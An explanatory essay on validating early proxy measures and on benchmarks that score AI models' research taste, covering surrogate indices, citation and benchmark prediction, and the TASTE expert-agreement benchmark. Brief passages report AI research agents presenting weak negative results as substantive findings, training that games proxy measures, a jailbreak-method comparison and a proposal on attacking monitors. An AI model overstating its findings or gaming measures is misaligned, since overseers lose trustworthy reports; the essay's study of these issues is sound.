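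They use two sets of data. One is an experiment that records who got the treatment and the early outcomes, but not the late outcome. The other records early and late outcomes for people outside the experiment. From the second set, the researcher fits a model that predicts the late outcome from the early ones. That prediction is the surrogate index:

index(*s*, *x*) = average of *Y* among people outside the experiment with early outcomes *s* and background *x*

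The researcher then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and subtracts the control group's average from the treated group's. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each extra point in mathematics goes with a chance of finishing school that is 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a chance that is 1 percentage point higher, the estimated effect is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

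The method makes three assumptions:

- Nothing besides the treatment explains the difference between the treated and control groups, once the researcher has adjusted for background. Random assignment takes care of this.
- The early outcomes together meet Prentice's condition.
- People inside and outside the experiment who have the same early outcomes and background have the same late outcomes on average. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

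An online advertiser can violate the last two by switching to clickbait. In past data, people who clicked on informative advertisements often went on to buy the product. Clickbait gets more clicks without making anyone want the product, so a model trained on the old advertisements will predict too many sales. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's site, reduces this error. Athey and colleagues make the same point about schools that teach to the test.

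These two sets of data alone could not contradict the three assumptions, because the experiment did not record anyone's late outcome.

### Nine years of job training

To test the index, Athey and colleagues applied it to an experiment whose long-term outcome was already known. GAIN, a Californian programme in the late 1980s, helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for 36 quarters (nine years). Over that period, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

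Athey and colleagues built their index from 13,725 people at three other Californian sites, then estimated the nine-year effect in Riverside from the first few quarters alone. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, which assumes the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index | Naive estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
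| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |
| 24 | 6.4 points | 8.5 points |

After six quarters, the index was close to the truth, while the naive estimate was nearly twice as high because the programme's effect faded. The index accounted for this fading because records from the other sites showed how weakly having a job early on predicted working years later.

This is a good result, but the test somewhat favored the method. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the answer was already in the early data. Only someone who knows the true figure can tell that six quarters are enough. A researcher who had stopped after three would have reported 4.2 points with a small margin of error.

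The comparability assumption also failed when tested. Among people with the same background and first six quarters, those in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than those at the other sites, by 1.1 percentage points, and the gap was too consistent to be chance. The estimate was still accurate, perhaps because a shortfall that affects treated and untreated people equally cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

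Unless we assume Prentice's condition, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 percentage points, so we can't tell from them whether the programme helped.

The index has done less well elsewhere. Across nine long-running randomised trials in development economics, it underestimated beneficial long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the early data missed some of the ways the programmes helped.

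### Tests on websites

Online companies have far more experiments to learn from. They run thousands of A/B tests a year, in which randomly chosen users see a changed version of a product. Most tests last only a few weeks, though the companies care whether people will still be customers months or years later.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked the method on 200 tests of Netflix's recommendations, which compared 1,098 altered versions with the existing one. They predicted each version's effect over 63 days from the first 14, then compared the prediction with what happened. The two led to the same statistical conclusion (better, worse or no clear difference) about 95% of the time. However, about 79% of the 63-day results showed no clear difference, which makes agreement easier. (The other percentages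 they report imply that agreement was at most 92.5%.)

Of the versions the index identified as improvements, 79% were clear improvements at 63 days, and none was clearly harmful. But the index identified only 65% of the clear improvements. Zhang and colleagues argue that a company can make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more tests, since each takes two weeks instead of two months. This makes sense for a company with many ideas to try, but it doesn't help someone with one important decision to make.

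*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked a surrogate index over a longer period. After the first month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from the effect on revenue over 18 months.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought it rare for a change to help at first and harm later, or the reverse. They also found it hard to improve on the short-term version of a long-term measure. But they mostly judged success by whether the early and late results led to the same decision. The naive estimate for GAIN would also have passed that test, because it had the right sign, even though it was nearly twice as high as it should have been.

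Reversals do happen, particularly when a change affects the quality of what people see. Facebook stopped applying some of its rules for demoting clickbait and similar material to a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, and viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. A two-week test would have led to the wrong choice in both cases.

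### What an AI evaluation would need

Anyone who judges an AI system by an early measure, such as the citations a research idea attracts or the tests a program passes, relies on the same assumptions, with the AI system in place of the drug. The past cases used to check the measure therefore have to include different systems or different ways of working. From a million users of a single model, a tester can learn that users with good early results tend to have good late ones, but the tester has to compare several models to learn whether those with better early results also lead to better late ones.

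Five models would not be enough either. If the correlation between their early and late results were 0.7, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from −0.48 to 0.98. With 30 models it would run from 0.45 to 0.85, but few testers will have late outcomes for 30 comparable models.

The cases on record may also be unrepresentative. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies tend to end ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, so the long experiments mostly involve moderate effects. If a new AI system improves the early measure far more than anything before it, the tester has to assume that the old relationship between that measure and the outcome still holds beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

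An early measure must also keep predicting the later outcome when people or machines change how they produce the early result. The workshop's participants generally agreed that an early measure works well only for experiments of the same kind. One of them described how optimising for the measure can spoil it. Suppose users who were active on day 7 of past experiments also tended to be active on day 60. A team that wants a good day-7 figure could send everyone a notification every seven days. More users would be active on day 7, but they would have no more reason to stay.

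Training an AI system on an early measure creates the same risk, because training reinforces any method that raises the measure, including methods that do nothing for the late outcome. Records of human work may contain few examples of those methods, so a strong relationship between the measure and the outcome in those records is weak evidence that the relationship will hold after training. Using several early measures helps if a method that inflates one leaves the others unchanged. It helps less if the developer trains the system on all of them, so a tester has reason to keep some out of training.

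Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, but that even a few such experiments can show whether an early measure works. Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a public library of early measures that have matched late outcomes in past studies. For job training, a nine-year study from the 1980s may still be a reasonable guide to a new programme. But developers often replace AI models after about a year, so by the time researchers had checked an early measure against three-year outcomes, the models they checked it on would be several generations old.

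## Research taste scored by later results

It can also take decades to learn whether a model has good research taste, meaning that the ideas it rates highly turn out to matter. Researchers therefore test whether models can predict earlier results, such as which of two methods will score higher on a benchmark (a standard test with a numerical score), which paper will attract more citations, or which journal will publish a study. Models trained on past examples predict these results fairly well, and in two studies they did better than panels of experts. However, nearly all the ideas in these tests came from published papers, so somebody had already thought them worth trying and reporting. AI systems have done worse when they had to plan and carry out research themselves.

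### Which method wins on a benchmark

A benchmark result is the quickest and clearest of these outcomes. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, and asked which would work better. The right answer was the method that scored better on most of the benchmarks in the paper comparing them. They collected 6,000 pairs from conference papers for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair included at least one method published after June 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

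Without extra training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did no better than guessing. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 pairs and gave it summaries of relevant earlier papers, it was right 77% of the time. Accuracy fell to 48% when they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five people judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). If we count only the most accurate person on each topic, picked after the results were known, the researchers were right on 27 pairs, two fewer than the system. They spent only about nine minutes on each judgement and worked from written summaries, whereas a researcher choosing a project can read the literature, ask colleagues or run a pilot. Their quick guesses were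 poor, but the comparison doesn't measure how well experts choose after careful thought.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another study. It was right on 21 of 33 comparisons (63.6%). This is their cleanest test because no model could have had access to the answers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Each comparison was between a new idea and the existing method it was meant to improve on. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the new ideas failed, and if most did, always choosing the existing method would also have scored well.

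*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses a larger set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, with 869 kept for testing. It compares the ideas in each pair on one benchmark rather than on a majority of several. A small model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% after training, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea in both orders, so blind guessing would score about 25%. The study has no human comparison.

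Two choices made this test easier than a real decision. First, the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the model learned from the results of ideas as new as the ones it had to judge. Second, the researchers removed the closest calls by keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations. Among the pairs they kept, accuracy was 71% on the closest and about 85% on the rest. On 705 pairs from newer leaderboards in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the model scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5.

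A benchmark win is good evidence that a method works on that benchmark, but not that the method is worth the resources it takes or that anyone needed a better score. Both ideas in each pair also share a goal, so these tests don't measure judgment about which goal to pursue.

### Citations

Citations allow comparisons between papers with different goals, and they exist in every field. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model on 720,341 pairs of papers to pick which paper had more citations. Each pair came from the same field and period, and the model was given only titles, abstracts and publication dates. The best version was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, but the study did not test people. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training, so the training mainly brought a smaller model up to the level of a leading one.

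The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, published after those it was trained on. Training also helped when the researchers compared papers linked to the same academic, so the model wasn't just learning to recognise prestigious laboratories. But citations depend on popularity as well as quality, because a paper on a fashionable topic has more readers who might cite it. The model's explanation of one correct answer included the two papers' "citation momentum" and a prediction that one topic would stay relevant longer than the other.

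Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total citations it can be expected to receive over all future years:

*I*(*p*) = E[*c*₁(*p*)] + E[*c*₂(*p*)] + E[*c*₃(*p*)] + …

Here *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations paper *p* receives in year *t*, and E is the expected value. In practice they have to use the citations received so far, which cover less than two years for the 2025 papers.

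Early citation counts can favor the paper with less impact. Suppose paper A gets 30 citations a year for three years and five a year after that. Paper B gets three a year for five years, until other researchers find a use for it, and then 20 a year. After two years, A leads by 60 citations to 6. After ten years it still leads, by 125 to 115. B overtakes it in the eleventh year and stays ahead. A model trained on two-year counts would learn to rate A higher, even though B has the greater impact by the definition above.

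Recognition can take much longer than that. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and other biologists largely ignored them until 1900. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses papers that become influential late. Cases like Mendel's don't show how common such papers are, but they matter for testing taste, because much of what people mean by taste is spotting important ideas before others do.

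Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, used an even shorter horizon. In one task, models pick the most cited of four papers from the same 2025 conference, based on citation counts from that November, only months after the conferences. Letting models search files of earlier papers and their citation counts raised accuracy by about ten percentage points on the citation tasks. The researchers call their benchmark "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check a citation count, but nobody can directly observe the quality of an idea.

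*TIGER* (2026), a paper on tailoring research ideas to a researcher's taste, cites TastyBench, an informal test from December 2025 that had less encouraging results. The test had models compare 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, then checked the resulting ranking against how quickly the papers gathered citations in their first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly when they saw only a summary of each paper's core idea. With the full introduction and methods, Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking. However, those sections often discuss the results, so the better score may not reflect judgement of the idea alone. TastyBench had no human comparison either.

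Tong and colleagues also used their citation model to train a second model to propose ideas. Three other language models rated its ideas above the untrained version's about 80% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so this result depends entirely on those models' ratings.

### Journals and prizes

Editors decide whether to publish a paper long before citations accumulate. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used those decisions as the outcome in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They reduced each of 120 articles from 19 management journals to a short pitch containing only the research question and its theoretical framing. Models and people then guessed which of four journal tiers each article came from. Each tier had 30 articles, so random guessing would score 25%.

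The best model trained on past articles scored 59.2%, while eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. The 48 journal editors and editorial board members on the human panel averaged 36.2% individually, and their majority vote scored 41.6% on the 89 pitches where it produced a clear answer. In seven other social sciences, with no human comparison, the best of the trained models scored from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

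Part of the trained model's lead probably comes from knowing where the cutoffs between journal tiers fall. The experts agreed moderately on which pitches were better but hardly at all on which tier each belonged in. General-purpose models showed a similar pattern. When GPT-5.2 only had to pick which of two pitches came from the higher tier, it was right 78.7% of the time, close to the 84.3% scored by a model trained on journal tiers. Gong and colleagues did not give the experts this easier task, so we don't know how much of the gap would have remained.

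A trained model could also learn which topics each journal tends to publish. The researchers doubt that surface clues explain the results, because the same models scored close to chance before training. But training on thousands of labelled articles is how a model would learn such clues. Models trained on management articles averaged between 32% and 38% in the other fields, so most of what they had learned applied only to management.

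A journal's tier counts as an anchor for the AI system's predictions because it doesn't depend on a grader's opinion of the system's answer. But it reflects other graders' opinions of the paper, which are unreliable. Gong and colleagues cite a review of 48 studies in which peer reviewers' agreement was only 0.17, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In both 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS machine learning conference had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

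Review scores are also a weak guide to later impact. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, looked up the papers' citations seven years later. They found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among accepted papers, but they did find one among rejected papers, so the reviewers seem to have been better at identifying weak papers than the best ones.

Prizes may be even harder to predict. Ye and colleagues asked 11 models to place each of 122 papers in one of four categories, from a secondary publication called "Findings" up to "Best Paper". The models scored between 0% and 33.6%, while random guessing would score about 25%. This could mean the models have poor taste, or that prize committees' choices depend partly on luck.

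### Discoveries

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could forecast scientific results. Their test, CUSP, covers 4,760 results from January 2024 to March 2026. The natural science results come from Nature, Science and Cell, and the AI results come from widely read papers and leaderboards. Models had to predict whether a result would appear by a certain date, which of four approaches would achieve it, and when it would appear. They also had to say how they would achieve it themselves.

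GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. All six models scored close to 50% when predicting whether a result would appear, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. They also predicted that results would appear later than they did, by an average of nine and a half months for GPT-5.4.

People did better than GPT-4o, an older model, on questions about 100 AI results. Given the same background material, people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and chose the right approach 67% of the time, while GPT-4o scored 52.5% and 40%. Many of the results were already public when the researchers recruited the participants, so some participants may have half-remembered an answer, even though the researchers told them to skip anything they recognised. Nobody compared people with GPT-5.4, which scored far higher than GPT-4o on choosing the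 approach in the main test.

The yes-or-no scores are hard to interpret as a measure of foresight. GPT-5.4 scored 50.3% on results that came out before its training data ended and 49.1% on later ones, so it failed even on questions whose answers that data could have included.

The way the researchers wrote the questions may partly explain this. They made many of the "no" cases by altering a published paper's claim. For example, one paper showed that certain drugs make morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice without worsening the opioids' effects on breathing and the heart. In the altered version, these drugs don't improve pain relief. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to the real claim and "yes" to the altered one. A model has to guess what a particular paper found, but a funder wants to know which projects will fail, and those rarely appear in Nature.

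All of these studies are backtests, but CUSP also includes some questions about the future, and one has resolved. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, was 79.6%, and CUSP asked models when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any model had predicted.

### Ideas that nobody tried

These tests can score only ideas that have results, which excludes most of the ideas a researcher turns down. Suppose a laboratory receives 100 proposals and funds 20, of which eight succeed. An AI system also picks 20, but the laboratory funded only five of them, of which three succeeded. The system's 60% success rate on those five is higher than the laboratory's 40%, but this doesn't show that the system has better taste, because nobody ran its other 15 picks. Depending on how those turned out, its full list would have produced between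 three and 18 successes, compared with the laboratory's eight.

Waiting longer doesn't narrow this range because proposals that were never run have no results, just as bail records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. The laboratory could narrow it by running a random sample of the unfunded proposals.

Publication filters the ideas further. Wen and colleagues needed a paper describing each method in a pair, so even the losing methods had been good enough for somebody to write up. A model trained on such pairs gets many comparisons between decent ideas and few examples of ideas that never worked. A laboratory choosing among untested proposals, perhaps hundreds written by an AI system, faces a very different mixture.

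### Carrying the ideas out

The most direct remedy is to pay people to carry out ideas that nobody has selected for success. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with 43 ideas about language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of 43 researchers received a random idea from topics they had chosen, without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it. Each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who also didn't know the ideas' sources then scored the finished projects.

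Other reviewers had already scored the same ideas as written proposals. The table gives average scores out of ten:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher on every measure as proposals but lower on every measure as finished projects. With only 43 ideas, the final difference could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell so much further. Reviewers' scores before the work correlated only weakly with scores after it. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the proposals that most excited reviewers tended to be less exciting as finished projects.

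The final scores are still opinions, but these reviewers could see whether the experiments had worked. The study is therefore a strong reason not to judge an AI system's taste by how good its proposals sound. It is weaker evidence about current systems because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024.

This method is expensive. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours and roughly $114,000 in researchers' pay, not counting computing. As calculated earlier, detecting 60% accuracy in choosing the better of two ideas takes 194 independent pairs, or 388 projects. At the same rate, those projects would take about 40,000 hours, which is around 20 years of full-time work for one person.

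### Letting an AI system do the research

A tester can also give an AI system a question, let it choose its own experiments and measure how far it gets. For example, the tester could ask it to invent a training method and compare the gain with that of a recent method developed by people. The gain wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work, and it would come from the system's own choices instead of published pairs. But a single task would be little evidence about taste in general, and a poor result could also come from mistakes in carrying out a good idea.

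Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents open-ended questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credits for experiments. The submissions' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

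The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled the authors' own. Their later decisions were worse. They tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented these as substantive findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

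The researchers who graded the papers knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on that question, so they could judge the work in far more detail than an ordinary reviewer. Their verdict is therefore more trustworthy than a typical review, but it is still an opinion, and it covers only two papers. The team plans to repeat these tests regularly, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

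In these tests, people had already chosen the question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an AI agent chose its own questions within a broad area and produced five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard, with low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody compared these reviews with human decisions, so they are weak evidence of how good the questions were.

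### Is choosing experiments most of taste?

Those who want to score research taste by results can reply that researchers rarely make major choices of direction. They mostly use their judgement to decide what to try next, and in AI research they often learn within days or weeks whether it worked. If taste consists mostly of these smaller decisions, testers can measure most of it. A laboratory that ran ten independent pairs of experiments a week would collect the necessary 194 pairs in about 20 weeks, well before developers replaced the model. The experiments would also include unpublished ideas, which would remove much of the selection bias.

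Even an imperfect judge of experiments could save a lot of work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, ten of which would succeed, and can try only ten. Choosing at random would find one success on average. Now suppose a model scores every idea and gives a successful idea a higher score than an unsuccessful one 77% of the time, the accuracy Wen and colleagues reported. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, trying the ten highest-scoring ideas would find between three and four successes. At 63.6% accuracy, the figure for unpublished ideas, it would find about two.

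This calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on a laboratory's untested ideas as it was on the researchers' pairs. The drop from 77% to 46% when Mule and colleagues moved to newer benchmarks in other fields is a reason to doubt that assumption, but a laboratory could check it within months by recording the model's choices before running the experiments. This prospective test would be much cheaper if AI agents did the engineering, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues.

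The claim that choosing experiments is most of taste is harder to defend. The agents in that study failed mainly at judging how much evidence was enough and when to abandon an approach. A test that only involves predicting which of two methods will do better measures neither skill. Choosing a worthwhile problem is another skill, and its results may take years to appear.

Good experiment choices might still indicate good judgement on these slower questions, but none of these studies tests whether the skill transfers. Testing this would require results for the chosen problems, which is why benchmarks such as TASTE rely on experts' agreement instead.

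## Research taste scored by expert agreement: the TASTE benchmark

When later results can't settle which research ideas are good, testers can ask experts which ideas they prefer and check whether a model picks the same ones. TASTE, a benchmark from August 2026, does this for AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers agreed with its answers about 77% of the time, while the best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. High agreement shows that the experts share a standard, but they could all be wrong in the same way. The benchmark is also too small to show how far models trail the experts.

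### Why not use outcomes?

Baig and colleagues wanted to test the parts of AI safety research that are hardest to check, such as judging which risks future systems will pose. Bowkis and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing safety research with capabilities research, where a researcher can train a model, test it on a benchmark and try again. A safety researcher can't safely release a powerful model to find out whether it will do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how far the results apply to the powerful model.

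That argument applies to only part of each proposal. TASTE's proposals describe experiments meant to take about four months. In one, researchers would test whether a model gets better at attacking a monitoring system after seeing how the system behaves in use. Anyone who ran the experiment would get a result, but it might take years to learn whether the result made AI any safer.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

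Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the four-month Anthropic Fellows Program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, and the team added some of its own and kept 45 in total. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question. A mostly automated process cut these to three per question, partly by favouring proposals that resembled the human-written ones. The team thought this preference improved quality but acknowledged that it made the proposals less novel.

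Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of an experienced full-time researcher). Four of them scored each question's proposals alone and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher and someone from the other pair preferred the same one of two proposals for the same question:

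| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose from 53% to 68% when discussion was combined with a filter for strong confidence, which only about a fifth of the comparisons passed. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Among confident researchers, agreement rose from 59% to 68% after discussion, but this could be chance because each figure rests on fewer than 80 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so if the improvement is real, it came from the conversation itself.

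Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can fix both problems. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In one case, a researcher liked a project as a simple first step while her partner thought it lacked novelty, and they kept their rankings after discussing it.

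To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer, or label. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions. The confidence and score requirements left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, reducing the set to 92.

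Scores from the other discussion pair matched 77% of the labels. This figure depends somewhat on which pairs the limit removed, and random removals gave between 70% and 82%. A more conventional measure gives 83%, but it requires one other researcher to have scored both proposals, which left Baig and colleagues with only 50 pairs. By comparison, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* that peer reviewers agreed 61% of the time about which of two conference submissions was better.

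### How accurate are experts who agree 77% of the time?

Suppose that two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

and therefore

*p* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

With 77% agreement, *p* is (1 + √0.54) / 2, or about 87%. The original 53% agreement would imply an accuracy of 62%.

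The 77% figure excludes seven of the 92 pairs because the other researchers never scored one proposal above the other. Counting those seven as half right lowers agreement to about 75% and *p* to 86%. Baig and colleagues also dropped individual ties within the other 85 pairs, which may inflate the figure slightly more. The formula also assumes that both researchers are equally accurate. If the confident researchers' labels were right 95% of the time, the others would need to be right only 80% of the time to produce the same agreement.

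Independence matters much more. Suppose that experts tend to favour one proposal in every pair, and that each expert separately picks it 87% of the time. They will agree 77% of the time whether or not it is the better proposal:

| Pairs in which the experts' favourite is better | Agreement | Each expert's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 77% | 87% |
| 70% | 77% | 65% |
| 50% | 77% | 50% |

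The ten researchers may have made the same mistakes, because Baig and colleagues recruited them from one fellowship programme and one research centre and gave them the same instructions about what makes a good proposal. Experts can also share biases with their colleagues. Bao and colleagues asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, and the scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own. Those hypotheses may have been better, but a group with similar backgrounds would favour them even if they weren't.

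### The models' scores

Kimi K3 came after Fable 5 with 59%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both were among the best models on agentic benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out long tasks with tools. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

Fable 5 got 55 of the 92 pairs right, or 60%. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and if 19 models all guessed independently, at least one would do so about half the time. There is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky, because its score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. But both tests used the same 92 pairs, fewer than half of the 194 independent pairs needed to detect 60% accuracy.

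The 92 pairs are far from independent. One researcher supplied 38 of the labels, and 40 pairs include one of four proposals that appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, researchers' agreement falls to about 70%, while Fable 5 scores 62%. A gap of eight points on 52 pairs could easily be due to chance.

The wording of the task also affected the results. The main test asked models to predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgement instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% and Fable 5's stayed at 60%. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. With the questions visible, Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions but only 31% on the 18 pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised five leading models'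 scores on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points. Part of the models' poor performance may therefore come from misapplying the instructions.

### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

AI companies train models heavily on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. If that training also improved research taste, the best models on agentic benchmarks should tend to do well on TASTE. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, and Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, beat both with 56%. This is weak evidence that the training doesn't improve research taste, because most differences between models are smaller than the margin of error, and rewording the task put Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5.

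A larger set of expert judgements gives the opposite result. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested models' reasoning about questions that evidence can't easily settle. Most of the index depends on how closely models match experts' ratings of 1,461 arguments about subjects such as philosophy and risks from AI. Opus 5 scored highest, with 73.6 ± 2.1 out of 100, and the leading models' scores have risen steadily since late 2024. So models that are better in general also tend to judge arguments more like experts do.

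Extra reasoning may not improve models' research taste much. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without their reasoning mode and found little difference in how well they ranked arguments. Their best guess is that models learn to reason mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. Research proposals may be even harder to judge, because a project's flaw may appear only when somebody runs it, whereas reading an argument is often enough to find its flaw.

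A low score on TASTE may also mean that a model doesn't know what these particular researchers like. Bao and colleagues found that existing models did little better than chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. A small model they trained on scientists' ratings was right 62% to 69% of the time in biology, depending on which quality the scientists rated. Baig and colleagues included examples of the researchers' ratings in the prompt, which helped some models but not others. The models often responded with crude rules about which techniques a researcher preferred.

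### Selection toward consensus

TASTE leaves out most of the choices that experts found difficult, just as outcome-based tests leave out ideas that nobody tried. Its labels come from researchers who were confident and saw a large difference in quality, so it covers the decisions on which a laboratory least needs advice. When researchers had weak or medium confidence, they agreed with the other pair about as often as they would have by guessing. Those choices have no expert consensus to test a model against, and a good score on the clear cases doesn't show that a model can help with the difficult ones.

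The selection process also favoured familiar ideas, because it chose proposals that resembled existing human work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures a related kind of agreement by checking whether AI agents anticipate the problems and methods that researchers later pursue. The paper cautions that matching those choices doesn't imply higher quality, because a proposal that matches none of them could be a valuable direction that people neglected.

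A model with better taste than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with a wrong label. If the labels are right 87% of the time, a model that always chose the better proposal would score 87%, still above the researchers' 77%. But if experts favour the worse proposal in 30% of pairs, as in the second row of the table above, the same model would score only 65%. It would appear to have worse taste than the researchers, and a model that copied their mistakes would beat it. Reciprocal scoring penalises better-informed answers in the same way.

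Cooper and colleagues allow for some of this in their index. They expect the best possible judge of arguments would score only about 85 out of 100 on the expert-rated part, because human ratings are noisy. They based that estimate on how much experts disagree, so it can't account for mistakes that experts share.

More data would reduce the noise in experts' judgments but not the mistakes they share. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,099 machine-learning proposals built from conference submissions, far more than TASTE's 50, but its labels are reviewers' soundness scores, which are still opinions.

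### Did anyone have enough time?

Researchers had very little time to judge each four-month project. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal, and they sometimes rated work outside their specialities. The models had even less opportunity to investigate, since they worked from about 250 words per proposal and never discussed their answers with another model.

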